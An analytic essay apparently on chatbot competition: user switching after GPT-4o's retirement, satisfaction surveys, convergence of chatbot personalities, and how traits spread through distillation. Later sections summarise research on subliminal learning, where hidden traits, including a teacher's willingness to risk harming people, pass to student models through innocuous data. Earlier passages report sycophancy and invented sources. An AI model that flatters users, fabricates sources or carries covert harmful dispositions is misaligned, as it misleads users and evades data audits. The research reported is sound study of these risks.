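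Over about a month in September 2025, ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from 78% to 73.8%, while Gemini's rose from 9.1% to 13.7%. TechRadar's *Google Gemini just saw a 46% spike in traffic* suggested that a backlash against ChatGPT's safety features might be helping Gemini. That backlash could partly have been about how ChatGPT talks to people, but Google's image generator was also attracting people in the same weeks.

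Some evidence also suggests that GPT-5 slowed ChatGPT's growth. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, says that growth in weekly users slowed after the launch, when many users complained about the new model. ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users in late July 2026, seven months later than OpenAI had hoped. The article also attributes the slowdown to competition from Gemini and Claude. Slower growth could mean that existing users left or that fewer new users joined, and new users would not have missed the old model's personality.

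In the third row, Claude's web traffic more than doubled in the month after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but the political boycott is a much better explanation than the withdrawal. A study that relied on monthly totals would greatly overestimate the effect of losing a warm chatbot. Weekly data can also mislead, because OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, in the same week that uninstalls peaked. That retirement may have added to the shift from ChatGPT to Claude, but it can't have started it, because Claude had already overtaken ChatGPT in downloads.

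A better natural experiment would compare two groups of subscribers, those who had been using GPT-4o and those who hadn't. Suppose monthly cancellations rose from 5% to 9% in the first group and from 5% to 7% in the second. The boycott and the arrival of better rivals affected both groups, so the estimated effect of losing GPT-4o would be the difference between the two increases:

(9 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 2 percentage points

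This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have reacted the same way. OpenAI has the records to do this calculation with real numbers.

Online posts are weaker evidence, but they suggest that people complained more than they left. The Decoder describes a study of posts protesting the loss of GPT-4o, in which only a few users considered switching to competitors such as Gemini. That makes sense, because only OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back, so users who missed it had more reason to protest than to leave.

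### Using several chatbots at once

People can also move some tasks to another chatbot because of its manner without giving up the first. A job applicant might keep using ChatGPT for recipes but take cover letters to Claude because Claude is more critical. Both companies would count the applicant as a user, even though ChatGPT would lose some of the conversations.

Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that about 20% of people who use AI apps have at least two. The true rate is probably higher, since this leaves out people who use one chatbot's app and another's website. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. With Grok, Claude and Character.AI, the figures add up to 116%, even though many adults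 use no chatbot, so some people must have used more than one. The OECD.AI team also found that people who visit smaller chatbots almost always visit ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini too.

The best study of how demand shifts between models covers software developers rather than chatbot users. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. He tracked how many tokens each model processed per day from January to April 2025 and looked at how use of competing models changed when a new one came out.

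When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta didn't obviously change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and then Gemini 2.5 Pro, use of both grew quickly without a clear fall in use of the other models Fradkin compared. He concludes that models differ in ways that matter to customers, and that some releases expand the market instead of taking business from rivals. This conclusion assumes that nothing else important happened at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter.

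Fradkin also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4% without its reasoning mode, compared with 72.9%). He suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, or that customers preferred the brand or the way Claude worked with their tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also new, and its free version had strict usage limits. Personality is therefore one of several possible explanations, and programmers may use "vibes" to mean that a model approaches bugs sensibly more than that it is pleasant to talk to.

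All four apps that Fradkin examined used a mix of models. Two were for coding, and the others, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, were for chatting with characters. SillyTavern's users relied most on DeepSeek and Claude, while Shapes Inc mostly used cheap, fast models from Google and Meta. The two character apps made very different choices, even though we would most expect people to pay for a model's personality in such apps if personality were decisive. The figures are totals for each app, so they don't show whether individual users switched between models.

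These results are hard to apply to ordinary users. Developers pay for each token, so they notice price differences that subscribers don't see. OpenRouter lets them change models without rebuilding their software, and they can write a system prompt that replaces much of a model's default manner. The sample is also heavily weighted towards programming. The two coding apps accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens used by the ten largest apps, and ChatGPT's own app isn't in the data.

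### What users say about their chatbots

In August 2026 the polling company YouGov published satisfaction scores for AI assistants in the UK, based on answers to its continuous brand survey between March and July. Claude scored 56.2, Gemini 46.5, ChatGPT 46.0 and Copilot 37.2, with Grok and Apple's Siri near the bottom. These are net scores, so dissatisfied users lower them, and they cover current and former users. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reported the scores without giving a sample size.

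The split between current and former users is more informative than the ranking. Grok scored 57.7 among current users, which is better than Claude's overall score, and −4.7 among people who had stopped using it, a gap of 62.4 points. Its poor overall result therefore comes largely from people who left. A divisive personality might explain this, but people could also have left because of its owner's politics or its limits on sexual images. People who quit a product usually think less of it whatever their reason, and ChatGPT, whose manner is much less divisive than Grok's, had an even wider gap of 63.7 points.

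Claude had the highest score among former users, which suggests that many of them left for reasons other than disliking it. Perhaps they finished a project or didn't want to pay for two subscriptions.

Other surveys produce different rankings. *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (Insurance Business) reports YouGov's American data, in which Claude again came first, with 59.3, but ChatGPT, with 53.5, was ahead of Gemini. *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (McIntyre, 2026) covers the American Customer Satisfaction Index's March survey of 2,711 people, in which Gemini scored 76 out of 100, Copilot 74, Claude and ChatGPT 73 each, and Grok 71. Among paying users, Grok scored 79, the same as Copilot and one point below ChatGPT.

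Claude has high satisfaction scores, but far fewer AI users prefer it than prefer ChatGPT. YouGov (2026) found that 30.0% of AI users in the UK preferred ChatGPT to any other assistant and 4.3% preferred Claude. In the US, the figures were 33.7% and 6.1%. Far more people have tried ChatGPT than Claude, and those who seek out a less famous chatbot may already have good reason to think it will suit them, so Claude's scores could partly reflect who uses it.

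None of these scores isolates tone. Someone who is satisfied with Claude might like its manner, its code or the absence of adverts. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, wrote that no systematic study had yet used one set of questions to compare people's satisfaction, frustrations and reasons for adopting competing chatbots. They surveyed 388 active users of seven chatbots to start filling this gap. Surveys of active users reveal more about why people choose a chatbot than why they leave one. To learn whether tone drove people away, a pollster would need to ask those who had recently left whether they would have stayed if the tone alone had been different.

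### What makes leaving costly?

People who switch chatbots lose the memories the old one stored about them. In a newsletter about the loss of GPT-4o, Ojha argued that switching is also emotionally hard, because people have to retrain a new AI "to be the colleague you remember".

Habit also makes switching harder. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have it. Growing habit may explain this, but people may also be discovering more things that ChatGPT does well. Visitors to ChatGPT's website came an average of 12 times in September 2026, compared with about 8 times for Gemini and Claude.

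Attachment to a chatbot's personality gives people a reason to stay with a company only while it offers that personality. Someone who loves GPT-4o has a strong reason to stay with OpenAI until it withdraws the model. After that, staying won't get them GPT-4o back, and a rival's chatbot may feel no stranger than the replacement. A company that encourages attachment therefore makes its own later changes riskier. Some subscribers also had a reason besides attachment to keep using GPT-4o, since OpenAI wrote that they had asked for more time to move their creative work to newer models.

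Users can make switching easier by asking their old chatbot to write down everything it remembers about them and pasting the result into the new one. Memory import tools simplify this. They can transfer facts and stated tastes, such as a preference for blunt feedback, but the new chatbot will still have its own sense of humour. Import should help the job applicant more than the person who misses GPT-4o. It could also make companies worry more about tone, because users who can take their memories with them have less reason to put up with a manner they dislike.

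### How much could a company lose?

GPT-4o's retirement gives a rough idea of how many subscribers a company might lose by withdrawing a popular personality. Perhaps 400,000 people a day were still choosing GPT-4o shortly before it was retired. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers in February 2026, so this was about 0.8% of them. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $96 million a year. The estimate leaves out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally and those who had already left in August 2025. But ChatGPT's paying users, including business accounts, rose from about 59 million in February to more than 100 million by December 2026, so OpenAI gained far more subscribers for other reasons than it lost by withdrawing GPT-4o.

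Smaller losses could still matter to the company without outsiders noticing them. If 1% of 100 million subscribers paying $20 a month left over tone, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in ChatGPT's website visits, which varied by about 15% between their lowest and highest months from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI seems to have trouble keeping subscribers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions that the rate at which they leave "remains a challenge", but gives no sign that tone is the cause.

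In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message warning that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. ChatGPT had its busiest month of the period on the web that same month. Turley had reason to worry about growth, since Gemini was catching up quickly and OpenAI was about to miss its target of a billion weekly users. But the public figures don't show people abandoning ChatGPT because it had become less warm. Fear of a mass departure over tone looks exaggerated, though it is more reasonable to fear losing a small percentage of subscribers. Under a flat monthly fee, that fear may be enough to influence how a company trains its chatbot.

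## Are chatbots from different companies becoming alike?

Few people seem to leave a chatbot over its tone alone, possibly because the alternatives sound much the same. Chatbots that sound alike have not necessarily converged, meaning become more alike over time, because they may have been similar from the start. Chatbots can also change a lot without converging. If ChatGPT and Claude both become more informal by the same amount, they remain as different as before.

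Most studies test a set of models once, so they measure similarity, even when their authors write that models "converge".

### Choosing between traits

Krishna and colleagues ran the most direct test of personality. They ranked the traits of nine companies' models by having each model choose between two traits at a time. For example, a model might be offered "structured" and "poetic" and asked how to get over a job rejection. If it answers with four numbered steps, the judge, a model called GLM 4.5 Air, will probably record its choice as "structured". The 144 traits form 10,296 possible pairs, so 10,256 random rounds average about one per pair and include each trait about 142 times.

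Krishna and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a trait's places in the two rankings, and n is the number of traits. The correlation averaged 0.76 across the 36 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were the most alike, at 0.91, and Alibaba's Qwen and a small model called Trinity were the least alike, at 0.64. With 144 traits, a correlation of 0.76 means that a trait's rank typically differs by about 29 places between two models, compared with about 59 if the rankings were unrelated.

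Maiya and colleagues, who devised the method, found an average correlation of 0.44 among three small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. After they trained all three towards the same personas, the correlation rose to 0.87. By this rough comparison, Claude and GPT-5.1 were about as alike as models deliberately trained to have the same character. The difference between 0.44 in this study and 0.76 in the other isn't evidence of convergence, because the models differed in size as well as age.

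Some traits ranked much more consistently across the nine models than others did. The table gives the average spread (standard deviation) of a trait's rank.

| Trait's average rank | Spread in places | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 100–144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

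Six of the nine models ranked "structured" first, and the others ranked it second, sixth and ninth. The rankings of "poetic" had a spread of 37 places, close to the 42 expected from random rankings. GPT-5.1 was the least inclined to choose creative traits such as poetic, playful and sarcastic. Its average score for them was 757, where 1,000 is neutral. On a chess-type scale, this means it would choose such a trait over a neutral one about 20% of the time. Models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral scored much closer to neutral.

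The pattern in the table is partly a result of averaging. A trait can average near the top only if nearly every model ranks it highly, while a trait that some models favour and others avoid ends up in the middle. Krishna and colleagues also conclude that models agree less about what to avoid than about what to express, but their top group is much smaller than their bottom one. The average spread across the top 50 traits is 14.8, close to the 15.7 at the bottom. The contrast between "structured" and "poetic" is more convincing than the one between the groups.

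Traits other than "poetic" and "patient" also changed rank substantially between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. "Conservative" climbed 61 places and "structured" went from ninth to first, while "idealistic" fell 62 places, "nostalgic" 52 and "enthusiastic" 47. The two OpenAI models' rankings correlated at 0.83, which was lower than the correlation between GPT-5.1 and a rival's model. The companies' chatbots could be converging, or they could have changed in parallel, if the Claude of 2024 was just as close to GPT-4o. Krishna and colleagues didn't test an older Claude, so their results can't show which happened.

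The study mostly used companies' smaller models, to save money, and covered only single replies, although a chatbot's manner can shift during a long conversation. If the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, tended to call any tidy answer "structured", all nine models would look more alike than they are.

### Avoiding the label "sycophantic"

All nine models avoided the trait "sycophantic", yet all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning. These results are compatible, because a model that doesn't choose that label can still take the user's side in a sober tone.

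A ranking also doesn't show how strongly a model tends toward each trait. A model could flatter people in half its conversations, and "sycophantic" would still rank 135th if the model tended even more strongly toward 134 other traits, such as being structured or patient.

### Why not give chatbots a personality test?

Psychologists often measure personality with questionnaires such as the Big Five, which scores people on extraversion, agreeableness and three other traits. Researchers could give the same questionnaire to every new chatbot and see whether the scores become more similar. Krishna and colleagues avoided such tests, citing research by Sühr and others that found two problems with the tests.

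Personality questionnaires can make different chatbots look alike because models tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Suppose a questionnaire asks for a rating from 1 to 5 of "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". A chatbot that answers 4 to both gets 4 points for the first and, because quietness counts against extraversion, 2 for the second. Its average is 3, the middle of the scale. A chatty model and a terse one could both score 3 this way.

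Models' answers to the questions also don't group together as people's do. People who say they keep a tidy desk are more likely to say they finish work on time, so adding up such answers gives a meaningful score for conscientiousness. If a model's answers don't group together this way, the total may not measure anything.

Maiya and colleagues also cite studies in which models' descriptions of themselves only weakly matched people's impressions of them. Judging a model's answers avoids this problem, but the trait test still relies on labels.

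### Do chatbots have the same ideas?

Two chatbots that keep offering the same metaphors will seem alike even if one has a warmer personality. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. Software converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and a similarity score near 1 means that two lists are almost the same.

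Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Two other models produced identical mottos beginning "Empower Your Journey", but Alibaba made both, so this match isn't evidence that chatbots from different companies are alike.

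Whether scores of 0.71 to 0.82 are high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a language and usually a format. They therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar models in the original study, so some companies' models may give answers that are hardly more alike than two answers with different ideas about the same subject.

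Schaeffer and colleagues still found an effect. In the original study, 61% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from pairs by the same model, so it is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that rival models give similar answers.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. That metaphor has been in use since ancient Greece, so perhaps most people would choose it too. The researchers paid people to write answers to find out, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

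*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared 102 people with 22 models on three creative tests, which PsyPost reports included listing unusual uses for a fork or a pair of trousers. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after the researchers controlled for how the answers were structured. Someone who wants a second creative opinion would probably get more variety from a friend than from another chatbot.

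Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* suggests that people's preferences among chatbots for creative work probably reflect the people more than real differences between the chatbots. That goes too far, because the tests compared ideas, and a writer may prefer Claude for how it words a criticism. Rewording a request can also change a chatbot's default answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this, for example by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective wordings reduced the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers they couldn't classify.

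### Have the answers grown more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave 68 models the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and also asked them for original uses of ten everyday objects. The models came from 12 companies and were released between March 2023 and July 2026. The researchers grouped them by release date into nine successive periods, then measured the distance between answers from different companies within each period. Distance is 1 minus the similarity score, so a lower number means the answers are more alike.

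| Task | Distance in the earliest period | Distance in the latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Original uses for objects | about 0.50 | below 0.40 |
| Real open-ended requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 |

Some companies released far more models than others, so Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per company per period. The distance fell every time on both tasks.

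This is the best evidence of convergence so far, but the fall on ordinary requests is small, about 6%. The larger fall comes from only ten objects, and repeating the analysis with other models doesn't show whether other objects would give the same result. Patel and colleagues also treated each list of uses as a single text, so the lists could have grown more alike because companies settled on a similar length and layout, while the uses themselves stayed just as varied.

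The average distance between chatbots' answers may also change when the mix of companies changes. Suppose three companies' answers are all 0.50 apart. A fourth company then enters with a model whose answers are only 0.10 from one company's and 0.50 from the other two's. The average across all six pairs falls to 0.43, although the original three haven't changed and still offer users as much variety as before. Following the same companies throughout would separate this effect from a general drift towards one style.

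### Can people still tell them apart?

Chatbots from the largest AI companies still have styles that are easy to tell apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on answers from 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The classifier identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) showed current models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

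The explanations that came with these answers describe three rather different writing styles. GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms. Claude uses dry humor, treats opposing views charitably and ends quietly. Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés, and invents sources and quotations in its news articles.

Chatbots can be easy to tell apart, however, without being very different. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes texts about diabetes in which ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar" and Gemini did the reverse. That habit could identify the chatbot without making much difference to a patient. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) notes that the five-chatbot classification still reached 88.9% accuracy with the words in random order, and 73.1% from formatting alone. Scrambling an answer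 removes its jokes and most of its tact, so much of what identifies a model has little to do with personality.

Recognition was also much worse outside the big three. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. It correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot, but it attributed nearly all texts by the next release, K3, to Claude. It did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT.

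Desai and colleagues think most of the confusion between open models and Claude arises because a model that doesn't recognise a newcomer may name a famous company instead. They make an exception for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose texts had Claude's dry wit and other habits far more often than those of earlier models from the same companies. The newer Moonshot and Zhipu models therefore seem to have become more like Claude, possibly because the companies trained them on Claude's answers.

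### Changing together and moving apart

Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, tracked changes in style by giving newer models essay prompts that other researchers had used in 2024. They compared how often six older and six newer models used the 150 most common words, and found that the largest difference was between the generations. The older models favoured formal words like "individuals" and "professionals", while five of the six newer ones were more direct and used "because", "not" and "truth" more often.

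Chatbots from different companies share that change, but they became less alike in some features as it happened. Contractions, such as "don't" and "it's", are a simple measure of informality. Rudnicka and Juzek counted them in essays about health misinformation.

| Company | Contractions per million words, 2024 | Contractions per million words, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,085 (GPT-4o) | 1,236 (GPT-5.4 Mini) |
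| Anthropic | 2,550 (Claude Haiku) | 30,612 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

Anthropic's model went from using about twice as many contractions as OpenAI's to using 25 times as many, or roughly one every 33 words. The companies' models also diverged in their use of safety disclaimers, which became more common in Claude models. Haiku 4.5 opened 46% of its essays with one, while only 0.2% of GPT-5.4 Mini's essays had one.

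These figures come from small models answering through developers' software, without the hidden instructions that ChatGPT or the Claude app add. GPT-5.4 Mini is also a lighter model than GPT-4o, so differences between the two OpenAI models could reflect size as well as age. Even so, users notice informality and caution, and the figures show no sign that competition had made the two companies' models alike in either.

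*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) likewise found that a few features distinguish AI writing in general from human writing, while a larger number vary between models. Someone who reads a lot of AI text may notice the shared features and conclude that all chatbots sound the same, but someone who uses two chatbots daily notices the differences.

### When values conflict

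Chatbots can also sound alike and still give different advice. Suppose a user wants help writing a reference for a friend who was often late for work. Two chatbots could both be polite and methodical, but one might leave out the lateness to be kind, while the other might insist on mentioning it.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested 12 leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. Models from different companies systematically prioritised different values. Where models disagreed most, they broke their written behaviour specifications 5 to 13 times as often, which suggests that many differences appear where the rules are vague or contradict one another. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the study found such problems even among models trained on the same specification. A company could therefore copy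 a rival's published rules and still produce a chatbot that makes different choices.

The researchers designed these scenarios to be difficult. Most requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet, don't require a choice between kindness and honesty, so the chatbots' everyday advice probably differs less.

### Trait by trait

Whether chatbots are alike depends on the trait, and for several traits nobody has good evidence about change.

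| Trait | Alike at one moment? | Becoming more alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly, methodical manner | Yes, strongly | Possibly, but only OpenAI's change is documented |
| Humour and poetry | No | Unknown |
| Siding with users | Yes in direction, less so in degree | Unknown |
| Ideas in open-ended answers | Yes, more than people's | Yes, slightly on ordinary requests |
| Informality and disclaimers | No | OpenAI's and Anthropic's small models moved apart |
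| Recognisable writing style | Not among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Some smaller rivals moved towards Claude |
| Priorities when values conflict | No | Unknown |

Chatbots' personalities therefore seem to be converging less than some people fear. There is a better case that chatbots increasingly share ideas, and that some smaller companies' models have come to sound like a larger rival's.

Filling in the row on humour wouldn't be very hard. Krishna and colleagues published their code, so someone could run the same trait choices, with the same judge, on models from 2024 that are still available. If the average correlation between companies were 0.6 for the older models, the rise to 0.76 by early 2026 would be good evidence of convergence. If it were already 0.76, the companies' models would have been this similar since at least 2024.

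## How does behaviour spread from one company's models to another's?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 sound much more like Claude than the two companies' earlier models did. Neither company can inspect Claude itself, but both can read its answers. A company might train a model on a rival's answers deliberately, or by accident because they appear in text collected from the web. It might also imitate the rival's published rules and features. Two companies could also end up with similar chatbots without any copying, because they pay the same raters and serve the same customers.

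### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Developers send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers and train the student to reproduce the rest.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

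Tone comes along with skill because the student learns to predict the teacher's whole answer, one token at a time. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

Here p is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher produced. Suppose the teacher outputs this about the flawed cover letter: "What a terrific letter! It's two pages and the advert wants one." The word "terrific" counts the same as the word "two". A developer who wants only the proofreading skill can discard answers with factual mistakes, but this answer has none, so its praise stays in the training data.

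Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, tested whether the habit of asking follow-up questions, which matters for engagement, could spread between companies' models. They instructed a "teacher" model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, to end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained small "student" models from three other developers on those answers without showing them the instruction. On new prompts, students based on Google's Gemma asked follow-up questions 89% as often as the teacher, those based on OLMo 81% as often, and those based on Alibaba's Qwen 45% as often. In a separate test with a Qwen teacher and a Qwen student, 99.6% of the student's answers ended in a question mark, compared with 5% for a student trained on the teacher's ordinary answers.

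If competition pushes one leading company to make its chatbot prolong conversations in habit-forming ways, distillation can spread this behaviour to the models of companies that faced no such pressure and never intended it.

A model trained by another usually picks up its teacher's tone along with its skills, but developers who make the effort can avoid some of this. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a teacher model that was told to use only Spanish while it taught science to a smaller model. With most training methods, the student also used Spanish. In the exception, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored them, using a formula that gives little weight to words the teacher favours but the student rarely uses. That student could match the teacher's results without picking up its Spanish.

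### Can a trait pass through numbers?

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, to the point of answering "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

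The original theory assumed that teacher and student began as copies of the same model. Write θ for that model's internal numbers and θ + d for the teacher's, where d is the small change that made it love cats. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J records how the output responds to each internal number. A small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's numbers by

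s = η Jᵀ J d

where η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this change and the one that created the cat lover is

s · d = η |Jd|²

Because a square is never negative, a small training step can't move the student away from the teacher's trait and will usually move it slightly closer, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student started as a different model, because its internal numbers don't correspond to the teacher's.

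Experiments mostly support the condition that both models must start from the same model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated requests. A student model that started from the same model as the teacher improved at counting letters by about 17 percentage points after training on those answers. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

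But the condition has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with the small open models Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards an animal showed a stronger preference for that animal than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in preference among them |
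|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

All rows but the last are for Pythia. Chance would rarely produce more than about 4% in the last row, so transfer between families is real, but it is far weaker and less reliable than transfer between copies of one model. The number lists apparently carried the preference partly through how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random ones that matched those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference.

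Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. One paper is titled *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, but Tang and colleagues obtained transfer without LoRA, which suggests that training runs that use more computing power aren't automatically safe from the effect.

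A teacher model's hidden traits can show up more clearly in a student model trained on more of its output. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teachers that each favoured one of 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference rose most for the teacher's favourite in only two of the 16 cases, and a teacher that favoured tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favourite gained most in 14 cases. The effect persisted between model families, though with more noise. A developer who tests a small sample of a rival's answers and finds nothing odd could still get an unexpected trait from training on the full set.

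Companies rarely distil lists of numbers, so an experiment with ordinary answers is more relevant. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to achieve a goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained student models on one version's answers or the other's, then gave them dilemmas in which a business goal conflicted with people's safety. IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 51.5% of cases after training on the cautious version's answers and in 28.1% after training on the reckless version's.

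The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions in the answers. Leaving those positions out of the training cut Granite's gap from 23.5 points to 9.5, while leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce it. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect. But when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher, Granite showed little difference. They also deliberately trained the teachers towards opposite dispositions, and two commercial chatbots may differ less.

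Behaviour can therefore pass between companies' models in hidden ways, but not reliably. A model trained on a rival chatbot's output probably picks up mostly visible habits, such as ending replies with a question or praising the user.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges, according to Just Security. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. The White House made its own accusation in April, which Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

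The most detailed allegations are in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory the three US security agencies issued in September. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

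ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to ABC News' request for comment.

Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private talks in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms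 and data.

This argument is almost entirely about skills, and most of those listed in the advisory are things like coding, mathematics and reasoning. A few are closer to personality. DeepSeek allegedly took "coach/assistant capabilities" and creative writing, and Alibaba customer-service dialogue. A model that learns to console angry customers must also learn a manner of doing so. But the agencies don't say that anyone tried to copy a chatbot's personality, and the companies may have regarded the tone as a harmless by-product or a nuisance.

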